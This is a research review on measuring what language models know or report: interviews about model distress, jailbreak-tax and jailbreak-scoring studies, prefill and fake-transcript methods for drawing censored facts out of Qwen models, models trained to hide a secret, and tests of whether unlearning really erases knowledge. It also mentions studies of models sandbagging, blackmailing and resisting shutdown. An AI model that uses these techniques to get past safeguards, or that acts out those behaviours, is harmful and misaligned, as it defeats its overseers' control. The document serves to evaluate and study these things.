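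Khadangi and colleagues call Claude's refusal a negative control. It shows that therapy questions don't produce such stories from every model. But Claude declined the role, and we need to know what a model with no distress to report would say if it accepted.

### The same questions from a colder interviewer

A later version of the paper adds 525 controlled sessions, which test the role explanation more directly. In one experiment, the researchers asked the models the same questions in four styles, with 25 sessions for each. They then gave the models the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

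| Style of interview | Average anxiety score | Scores in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist, who reframes each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interviewer who invites the model to disclaim feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

The models recognised the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognition can't explain the difference. The score depended almost entirely on the interviewer's style.

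The prompts also influenced the zeros. The last prompt instructed the models to say so if presenting themselves as having feelings would be misleading, and in that case to describe their functional limits instead. Even the neutral prompt discouraged extra narrative. These instructions led the models towards low scores much as the warm therapist led them towards high ones, so we can't use either set of scores to determine whether the models have anything like anxiety.

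Khadangi and colleagues think something stable underlies the models' answers. Whatever their style, the models kept returning to training, evaluation and constraint, and expressed some shame and fear of replacement. When the researchers asked each question in a new chat, these themes came up 96% as often as in one continuous conversation, so the models weren't just building on their own earlier answers. But every new chat began by assigning the role again, so this result can't rule out role-play.

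The researchers also note that the first answers contained the same number of the themes in both conditions. That comparison is uninformative because the models had no earlier conversation to draw on in either case.

Other experiments removed the therapist. The themes were at least as common in a simulated performance review, but the researchers had asked what failures the model worried about and how it handled pressure. In another experiment, they told the models to call themselves "the model" and use unemotional language. Shame no longer appeared in any of the 175 answers, but 60% still referred explicitly to training.

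Telling the models outright that they didn't see their history in emotional terms had no clear effect, which is probably the best evidence that they weren't simply playing a role. But they were still in the role of client, and the correction mentioned shame, punishment and being replaced, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept those themes going.

Most of the claims that persist when a chatbot's role changes are true and unsurprising. A company trained these models, people evaluate them, and there are limits on what they may say. These facts naturally come up in a model's output about itself, and some of the questions asked about them directly. The emotional content that made the transcripts striking mostly depended on the prompt. It still matters because people use these chatbots for emotional support, and a user who is warm towards one may get back a story of shame and fear, whether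 or not the model has such feelings.

### What would rule out a role

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared ape-language research with research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Their demands also apply to what chatbots say about themselves. They want researchers to count how often a behaviour occurs instead of relying on striking examples, and to include a control condition that tests a more mundane explanation. Researchers should also, in their view, define in advance what would count as evidence and avoid words like "pretend" or "understand" where the experiment doesn't justify them.

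The mundane explanation is often that the model did what it was told. In one study that has been criticised, researchers told models to answer questions about dangerous topics incorrectly, compared these answers with those given under an instruction to answer correctly, and warned that models might hide their abilities. The result also fits a general tendency to follow instructions.

One proposal is to keep the structure of an experiment and change the story. For example, researchers have found that a model told to finish a task at all costs, and also to shut itself down, sometimes does one and sometimes the other. A model given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend might waver in the same way, but that would sound less alarming.

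The equivalent for the therapy study would be to have Gemini answer the same questions while playing a retired chess computer or a rival company's chatbot. If those characters were equally ashamed and anxious, the distress would belong to the role rather than to Gemini. Khadangi and colleagues list assigning other model identities among the experiments still to be done.

The strongest of the objections Summerfield and colleagues anticipate is that the capability alone is dangerous. One contrived story in which a model blackmails somebody is enough to show that it can. They reply that the risk is of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is only partly reassuring, since the person giving the instructions may want the blackmail. Their analogy with an actor who plays a gangster also fails once a model has a real email account, because the model can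 then do real harm, while the actor only pretends to.

Another objection is that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the possible consequences are so serious. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence for it. They are right that the seriousness of a harm doesn't make it more probable, but it can justify acting at a lower probability.

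Neither objection gives much support to claims of distress. One transcript is enough to show that Gemini can describe itself as traumatised, which nobody doubts. But a transcript can't help us judge whether the description is true until we know how Gemini answers the same questions when playing a character it is plainly making up.

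## Answers that models were trained to withhold

People can often check the answers that developers train models to withhold, whereas nobody can check a chatbot's account of its own distress. Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, for example, and Chinese developers also train theirs to avoid or misstate politically sensitive history. Even when someone gets past this training, the model may give a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, or may only have guessed correctly.

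### Wrong answers from a model that knows better

Only an expert can tell whether a jailbroken reply about a weapon is any good, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the same model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that are easy to mark. They used school and competition mathematics, and multiple-choice biology questions from a test of biosecurity knowledge.

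The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject, and fine-tuned some on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded school mathematics problems to be about crime or weapons, keeping the solutions the same. Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of ordinary school problems when given the instruction and 95.5% after the fine-tuning.

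The researchers then tried eight jailbreaks and marked the answers on five benchmarks. They left out replies in which the model still refused, and measured the damage like this:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced that accuracy by up to 92%, to about 8%. But the model could still do the mathematics. Its accuracy recovered fully when the researchers countermanded the instruction to refuse, and fine-tuning the model to answer again preserved most of it. In one example, a model correctly answered "20 kilograms" to a problem about workers who earn cargo. When the cargo was drugs and a jailbreak had overcome the refusal, the model misapplied the workers' pay rises and answered 7.

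How often a jailbreak gets an answer is a poor guide to how good the answers are. Some jailbreaks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. Larger models didn't lose a smaller share of their accuracy, and harder problems didn't consistently make the loss worse.

A wrong answer under a damaging jailbreak is therefore almost no evidence of ignorance. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can solve school problems, and the jailbroken model gets one wrong. Under the worst jailbreak, a model with Llama's ability would be wrong about 92% of the time, and a model without it nearly always, so the evaluator's estimate should fall only to about 48%. If the model got the problem wrong without any restriction or jailbreak, the estimate should fall to about 6%.

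Multiple-choice scores also need to be adjusted for guessing. Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 79.2% of the biology questions correctly. Each question has four options, so a jailbreak that reduced the model to random guessing would still leave it with a score of about 25%, and the tax would be only 68%. Those correct answers would not be evidence that the model knows biology.

Running the same jailbreak on harmless questions with known answers gives an estimate of how often it fails when a model has the knowledge, although the failure rate may differ for dangerous subjects. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to unrestricted versions of their models, which would allow the same measurement on dangerous subjects.

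### Fluent replies that are made up

Treating every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak is equally misleading. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, found that many supposed successes were hallucinations. Some replies were off topic or argued against the request, and others gave fluent but factually wrong instructions.

Human experts reviewed 200 replies and judged 90 to be harmful and 110 not. The BabyBLUE paper then compared three automatic ways of scoring the same replies. AdvBench looks for stock refusal phrases, and HarmBench uses a trained classifier. BabyBLUE, the paper's own method, adds checks on whether a reply is coherent, whether any code in it works and whether its claims are correct.

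| Scoring method | Harmful replies flagged, out of 90 | Other replies flagged, out of 110 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 40 | 55 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench | 70 | 40 | 2.1 |
| BabyBLUE | 68 | 11 | 7.6 |

AdvBench's ratio is below 1, so a reply was slightly less likely to be harmful if AdvBench counted it as a success. Half of the sample came from prompts that Mei and colleagues wrote or adapted to cover made-up content that is hard to detect, so the two older methods may do better on more typical replies.

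Even HarmBench flagged more than a third of the replies that experts considered harmless. A count of "successful jailbreaks" can therefore be a poor measure of what a model knows, even if it fairly measures how often the model stops refusing. Establishing what the model knows requires checking the content, ideally against answers written before anyone has seen the replies.

### Censored models and a list of facts

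The facts that politically censored models withhold are mostly public, so researchers can check the models' replies against them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse to answer, give false information or praise the government. Because the models sometimes answer correctly, the researchers infer that they know the truth and that their training suppresses it.

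They began with 960 questions that another language model had written on 12 sensitive topics. They sampled five replies to each question from Qwen3-32B, had GPT-4.1 score their accuracy, and kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, subject to limits on each topic. They set aside ten for tuning their methods and used the other 90 for the test.

The correct answers came from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, which replied to each question 20 times. A program split the replies into separate factual claims. After duplicates were removed, a third company's model checked the claims, and those that appeared in at least three of the 20 replies were kept. This gave over 1,500 reference facts.

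The researchers then sampled ten replies to each question from each censored model. A grading model marked each reference fact as mentioned, contradicted or absent in each reply. The researchers pooled the ten replies by counting a fact as mentioned if more replies stated it than contradicted it, as contradicted if more replies contradicted it than stated it, and as absent if no reply addressed it.

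Pooling replies picks up facts that a model rarely mentions. If a fact appears in 10% of replies and no reply contradicts it, a pool of ten replies has a 65% chance of including it (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Individual replies from Qwen3-32B to the plain question mentioned 44.9% of the reference facts on average, but ten replies together mentioned 68.8%.

By the same arithmetic, a model that guesses a fact in one reply out of ten and otherwise leaves it out also has a 65% chance of getting credit for it. Comparing mentions with contradictions helps if wrong guesses contradict the fact. For example, a model that guessed the year of an event afresh each time would usually be wrong, so the pooled result would normally be "contradicted". The comparison doesn't help if the model leaves the fact out whenever it doesn't guess it.

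The pooled results for each method were:

| Method | Qwen3-32B: mentioned | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: mentioned | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Prefilled reply | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Prefilled user message | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
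| Continuing a transcript | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Version altered to refuse less | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Steering | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Sixteen example answers | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain question | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

The remaining facts in each case were absent. Steering means adjusting a model's internal activations while it writes, here in a direction associated with truthful statements. The examples were the model's own correct answers to general questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds.

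The best method depended on the model. Fine-tuning on honesty raised the smaller model's score by almost 47 points but the larger one's by less than nine, and telling the smaller model to be truthful made almost no difference. A researcher who had tried only telling it to be truthful might have concluded that the smaller model knew roughly a quarter of the facts.

Casademunt and colleagues also tried two of the best methods on three much larger Chinese models. The table gives the pooled share of facts that the models mentioned, with the share they contradicted in brackets.

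| Model | Plain question | Continuing a transcript | Sixteen example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% (24.8%) | 86.7% (2.0%) | 92.0% (3.6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% (30.8%) | 91.7% (2.2%) | 87.4% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% (32.2%) | 80.5% (7.2%) | 67.2% (20.1%) |

No method removed all the falsehoods. With the transcript method, 16.9% of Qwen3-32B's replies still contradicted at least one reference fact, down from 36.6% for the plain question. For the smaller model the figure was 29.4%. The scores don't show whether these falsehoods are censorship that the method failed to overcome or ordinary mistakes by a model that never learned the fact.

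### Do occasional correct answers show suppressed knowledge?

The researchers chose questions on which Qwen3-32B scored low, which makes it harder to tell whether a model is concealing an answer or doesn't know it, since either can lead to a low score. Refusals scored 50 out of 100, so the selection favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over those it always refused. The percentages therefore describe these 90 questions, not the share of censored history that the models know.

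Selection doesn't explain the improvements. Some of the chosen questions probably scored badly by chance in the first five replies, and new replies to them would score better on average. This affects both sides of the comparison, because the researchers also drew new replies for the plain question. The three larger models weren't used to select the questions, and the best method raised their scores by 41 to 66 points.

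The reference facts are a bigger problem because they differ so much in how easy they are to guess. One question is about when Li Hongzhi, the founder of the Falun Gong spiritual movement, left China and where he settled. Its reference facts include the year 1996, which would be hard to guess, and the United States, which would not. Another question is about an incident in the Hong Kong metro in August 2019. One of its reference facts is that videos of the incident circulated widely on social media, which would be a safe guess about almost any such incident. The rule that a fact must appear in at least three of GPT-4.1 mini's replies probably favours easily guessed facts.

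Because the facts came from one model, the test also partly measures agreement with that model. A second model checked the facts, but the two could share an error or have learned from the same sources. GPT-4.1 mini scored 97.8% against a list made from its own replies, so that figure is a ceiling for the scoring method, not a measure of the model's historical knowledge.

Qwen3-32B's replies about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, show how a model can score well while making things up. The question was how the authorities had treated his relatives and associates after the prize. His wife was Liu Xia, but different replies call her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie, Zhao Weigui and Zhu Yu, and each still got credit for 8 to 11 reference facts. Another reply, which calls her Liu Xiaoyu, got credit for nine facts and was marked as having no contradictions. Anyone who knew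 only that Liu was an imprisoned dissident could guess that the police watched his family and restricted their movements.

Several other replies name Liu Xia and say she was under house arrest, and some give her husband's 11-year sentence. Those details are much stronger evidence, since a model that had never learned them would be unlikely to produce them. The wrong names may mean Qwen3-32B learned her name only weakly, or that some elicitation methods interfered with its recall, as jailbreaks did with Llama's arithmetic.

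Some of the prompts also suggest what the answer should be. The transcript method presents the question as part of a document about a "censored Chinese AI system" that has just dodged it. The document then analyzes the reply, saying that the AI gave the answer approved by the Communist Party and that an objective AI would answer differently. The model continues from the words "Unbiased AI:". This pushes the model to contradict the official account, as most of the reference facts do. A model that knew little about an event could get a fair number of these facts right by describing protests, arrests and surveillance.

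Prefilling the reply reveals less to the model, because the prefilled words only restate the question as the start of a statement, such as "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees". But the question may already presuppose something. For example, asking how officials treated a dissident's relatives implies that the treatment was notable.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from methods that don't mention censorship. Sixteen example answers on topics such as watermelon seeds give no hint about Liu Xiaobo, yet they worked about as well as the transcript with Qwen3-32B (85.9% against 85.1%) and better with DeepSeek-R1. Adding unrelated chat to the prompt also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more honest, so the examples seem to work mostly by weakening the model's tendency to censor. The transcript did better than the examples by 11 points with the smaller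 Qwen3 model and 13 points with Qwen3.5-397B, and some of that difference could come from its hints.

Casademunt and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning data couldn't have taught the models the missing facts because none of it concerned the sensitive topics. That is convincing for names and dates. But fine-tuning can also change a model's outlook, which affects what it guesses. Training on ordinary chat answers made the models more truthful, while training on DeepSeek's answers to the same questions did not. The researchers suggest that the ordinary answers, which a Western model had written, may have led the models to adopt "non-Chinese values". A model with a more critical view of the Chinese government would guess more of the reference facts, even if it had never learned them.

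The models could also often recognise their own false replies. When the researchers presented the replies as another model's work, Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and 8.3% of the truthful ones. It may have known the facts, but it may also have picked up on the distinctive style of official propaganda, since the researchers had asked it to look for bias and evasion as well as errors. When they instead asked the smaller model whether its own last reply had been inaccurate or biased, it said yes more often after truthful replies (51.6%) than after untruthful ones (20.5%).

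These models very probably know a good deal that they normally withhold. The evidence for any particular percentage is weaker, because the scores combine details the model recalled with claims it could have inferred from the question.

### A control with invented events

A control with invented events would show how many facts a model gets credit for when there is nothing to know. For each real question, researchers would write a counterpart about a person or event that doesn't exist, such as the treatment of an imaginary dissident's family after an imaginary prize. The counterpart would match the original in topic, period, wording and how much of the answer it reveals. The researchers would also adapt the list of reference facts, changing only the names, dates and places.

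They would then use the same prompts, draw ten replies and pool them in the same way, without telling the grading model which events were real. If the transcript method produced 85% of the real facts and 70% of the adapted ones, most of the score could come from the question and the prompt. If it produced only 5% of the adapted ones, guessing would explain very little of the score. Comparing the two rates separately for names, dates and general claims would show which kinds of facts are worth counting.

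This control could make guessing look rarer than it is. A model may reply that it has never encountered the imaginary dissident, but guess freely about Liu Xiaobo because it recognises his name. To detect such guesses, researchers could add false but plausible claims about the real events to the reference lists. If replies named Liu's wife as Zhang Lili about as often as Liu Xia, one reply with the correct name would be weak evidence that the model knew it. Questions about real events that happened after the model's training ended would also work as a control, provided that the model couldn't search the web.

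### Models with a planted secret

Another way to be sure of the answer is to put it there. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. (Other researchers have hidden skills behind a password in a similar way.) They made three kinds of model:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, "gold", "moon" or "flag", but never says it. The word itself doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to work it out from the hints that it learns to give.
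- The second gives advice that assumes the user is a woman, or in another version a man, and denies knowing the user's gender.
- The third obeys an instruction in its prompt written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of characters, but doesn't reveal what the instruction says.

Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers confirmed that the models had learned to use them. They asked the first kind of model to give hints about a word of its choice, which should have been the secret one. They gave the second kind multiple-choice questions whose right answers depended on the user's gender, and the third kind coded instructions that it hadn't seen in training. All three did about as well as ordinary models whose prompts plainly stated the secret. The original models, without the extra training, scored at or near chance.

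In the main test, a smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. Prefilling the reply with words such as "My secret is:" worked best, and with this method the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the second and third kinds of model.

"My secret is:" is a leading prompt, since any model will continue it with something. For the gender secret, the researchers accounted for this by testing both versions of the model and averaging the results. A prompt that always produced "female" would be right for one version and wrong for the other, so it would score 50%. If the method was right 90% of the time with each version, the answer "female" would be nine times as likely to come from the version whose secret is "female" as from the one whose secret is "male".

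By contrast, a model that reveals the coded instruction shows that it can decode Base64. Its weights needn't contain the instruction, because the instruction is in the prompt. The model could already decode some Base64 before the extra training.

Prefilling worked less well on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. It worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. They knew that the model had learned the word, so they could treat the first result as a failure of the method. With a censored model, they would have had to consider that the model might not know the answer.

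But a planted secret may be unlike anything that a model conceals in practice. Each secret was a single word, one of two genders or a short instruction, and the models learned to hide it in one round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets arising from the several stages of ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. Planting a secret can also easily leave artificial traces. For an earlier draft of their paper, they hadn't yet mixed unrelated chats into the training data for two of the three kinds of model, and methods that read the internal activations did unrealistically well on the secret word.

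Researchers could get closer to natural censorship by training a model to deny facts that it gives reliably, even when the question is reworded. The original model's answers would show what it knew before this training, much as Llama's original accuracy did for the jailbreaks. As controls, researchers could give the model the same training on facts it hadn't known. The suppression would still be artificial, but the model would have acquired the suppressed knowledge in the ordinary way.

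A method's success with planted secrets seems to be a poor guide to how well it will work on censored models. Having the model write part of the user's side of the conversation worked almost as well as prefilling the model's reply on the gender secret and the coded instruction, with success rates over 90%. On the censored Qwen3 models, it was the worst method tested. Qwen3-32B mentioned 53.6% of the facts with this method, compared with 68.8% when simply asked.

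## Facts that were supposed to have been erased

Instead of training a model to withhold knowledge, developers can try to remove it. The sure way is to delete every document that contains the unwanted facts and train a new model from scratch, but this is usually too expensive. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model without damaging the rest.

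A model that stops answering after unlearning may have lost the fact, or it may retain the fact and no longer state it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried one kind of training that strongly prevented a model from producing harmful answers. The model could still recognise those answers in multiple-choice questions.

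Rewording a question is sometimes enough to recover knowledge that was supposed to have been erased. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. After unlearning, one version of Llama 3 got 1.0% of the cybersecurity questions right, and 17.8% when the researchers translated them into Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing, but the model left most of the questions unanswered. When it did answer a Farsi question, it was right 46.8% of the time, about as often as the original model had been in English (46.6%). It may have answered the easier questions, but translating a question doesn't reveal the answer, so some of the knowledge had probably survived.

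### Retraining on other facts

Some researchers fine-tune the model on the erased facts and see how quickly they come back. But this also teaches the facts, so a model that had really lost them would get them back too. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining on some of the facts and testing the model on others:

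1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Suppose a model has undergone unlearning on two sets of facts, T and V. T includes the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and V that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975. Nobody can work out the second fact from the first. If retraining the model on hundreds of facts from T restores its accuracy on V, the facts in V must have been in the weights all along. The method works only if unlearning suppressed both sets in much the same way, so that undoing the suppression for T also undoes it for V.

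The test works only if the two sets are independent. WMDP, for example, contains two nearly identical questions about the purpose of a program called "iocupdate" in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, retraining would teach the model the answer, and a fact that unlearning had removed would look like one it had only hidden. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that depend on a shared skill, which left 785 of 3,260 questions.

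They also give a formal definition of what the test is looking for. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the model would have learned that year instead. The definition requires that nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year the model had originally learned. High accuracy on V shows that an unlearning method fails this standard, but low accuracy can't prove that it meets it.

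### What came back

Deeb and Roger mostly tested Llama 3 8B, using four sets of facts:

| Dataset | Facts | How they chose T and V |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and when they happened | At random |
| MMLU | Exam questions on many subjects | From different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | At random |
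| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | At random |

The model had learned many of the answers in the first three sets during its original training. It couldn't have learned the birthdays then, so the researchers fine-tuned it on them before the unlearning.

They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient Difference trains the model to minimise

loss = −(loss on the facts to erase) + α × (loss on text to keep)

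The minus sign makes the erased facts less likely, and α sets how much weight the rest of the model's knowledge gets. RMU disturbs the model's activations when it processes the unwanted material. Random Incorrect Answer trains the model on wrong answers. The researchers wrote the facts as ordinary sentences for the unlearning but as four-option questions for the retraining and the test. They used 628 questions for T and 157 for V, and repeated the experiment with a different V.

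They summarise the results with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise any model's score.

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the erased years. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites other research with a similar conclusion, that existing unlearning is about as easy to undo as safety training and mostly hides knowledge.

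### Subtracting lucky guesses

Like the jailbreak tax, the recovery rate needs adjusting for lucky guesses. Suppose that after retraining, the original model scores 70% on V and the unlearned model scores 25%, which is what random guessing would score on average on four-option questions. The recovery rate is then 25/70, or 36%, although the unlearned model has recovered nothing.

Subtracting chance from both scores fixes this:

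corrected recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy − chance) / (original model's accuracy − chance)

In the example this is (25 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 0%. The correction matters much less when the recovery rate is high. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 61.6%, and the corrected rate would be 81%, so Deeb and Roger's main result still holds.

For the birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A rate that low leaves little room for any real recovery. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. Even if the model that knew the birthdays had scored 100%, a model that had never seen them would have had a recovery rate of 31%.

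Luck probably explains why the control scored above 25%. Pure guessing on 157 questions typically gives a score within about 3.5 points of 25%. The researchers also report the best result from several learning rates and stages of training, and the best of several chance scores tends to be above 25%.

Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, experiments with planted facts make unlearning look more effective than it is, though the evidence comes from only one dataset. The result was also sensitive to a small change in that dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the erased birthdays. After a reviewer asked about the duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered the birthdays. It isn't obvious why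 duplicates with conflicting birthdays would have helped.

To check whether the test would have detected the birthdays if the model had only been hiding them, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain them. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, while training the model to keep giving other people's birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to erase but was 82% on the ones to keep. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the birthdays to erase from 35% to 83%.

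So the test can find facts that a model selectively suppresses. Deeb and Roger warn that it might still fail if a model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, because undoing the suppression of T would then leave V suppressed.

### Training on unrelated text

Doshi and Stickland also retrained unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The table gives the models' scores on WMDP's biology questions.

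| Model and unlearning method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Doshi and Stickland trained for 1,000 steps, but in most cases 100 were enough. The web pages may have included some biology, but so little training could hardly have taught the models the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. They conclude that unlearning had given the models a filter that made them refuse to answer.

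In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) similarly hypothesize that unlearning adds one mechanism that suppresses all the erased facts, and that retraining on some of those facts removes the mechanism. Sondej and Yang think that unlearning damages parts of the network that many facts share. When they made a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the same change weakened its recall of Spain's capital 84% as much. Training on any text that uses the same parts can repair this damage. In all of these accounts, the facts are still in the weights.

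In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few texts related to the erased facts restored them fully, but fine-tuning on unrelated texts did not. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on WMDP's cybersecurity material restored knowledge from its biology material, and vice versa. It is hard to explain that result by saying the model learned the restored knowledge from the fine-tuning text.

### Models that never learned the material

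Subtracting 25% assumes that a model without the facts would guess at random, but it may do better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Retraining on T could teach a model this trick even if no fact in T helps with any fact in V. Sondej and Yang suspect that guessable questions account for some of the recovery in their experiments. The longest option was correct for 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, and for 14% of the others.

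A model may also have learned the answers from documents that nobody tried to erase. *SHRED* (2026) finds that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the texts that researchers use for unlearning, so even perfect removal of those texts might not bring accuracy down to 25%.

A better estimate of the floor is the score of a model that never learned the material but had the same retraining. Suppose that after retraining the original model scores 70%, the unlearned model 45% and the never-taught model 40%. With a floor of 25%, the corrected recovery rate is 20/45, or 44%. With the never-taught model's score as the floor, the rate is 5/30, or 17%. Most of the apparent recovery would then be guesswork or new learning.

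O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights each on filtered text. They had another model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter then removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the training data. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text.

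O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the documents about biological threats to see how much training they would need to learn the material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on about 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. The 300 million tokens are still only about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the models' original training. The researchers acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, but they expect good training material to be harder to get.

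They also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted topics, to the unfiltered model. The resulting model scored lower on multiple-choice questions than the filtered ones, so a model that was suppressing its knowledge appeared to know less than models that had never had it. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change.

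The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so web search has to be off here, as it was for the song lyrics.

Filtered models aren't perfect controls either. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so their models probably missed some ordinary biology too. An unlearned model might do better than a filtered one after retraining simply because it kept its general biology. The filtered models are also small, and the team didn't try to make them competitive with others of their size. For a large commercial model, training a second version without the material would cost about as much as training the first. But the filtered models and the unfiltered one are public, so researchers can at least use them to test unlearning methods.

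### Unlearning that survives retraining

Since Deeb and Roger's study, some unlearning methods have done much better on their test. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, tries to avoid damaging what facts have in common. Before each update, it removes from the calculation the patterns that appear across many texts, so the update mostly affects what is specific to the fact. Sondej and Yang also stop unlearning as soon as the model's loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. In their experiments, unlearning done before that point mostly survived retraining, but retraining usually reversed any done after it. They think this explains the results of Deeb and Roger, whose experiments allowed much more damage.

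Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, developed this idea further. Most of the variation in a model's internal activations lies along a few directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly shifts the activations along these directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of the shift. In a simplified mathematical analysis, the share that retraining reverses in t steps is roughly

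1 − exp(−cσ²t)

where σ² is how much the activations normally vary in that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse. Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, concentrates the unlearning on these less important directions. They combined it with CIR and compared the result with RMU alone on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Facts | Original model | RMU: before and after retraining | CIR with MCU: before and after retraining |
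|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, 49.8% | 22.8%, 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, 54.6% | 25.9%, 31.6% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0%, 64.3% | 25.9%, 30.9% |

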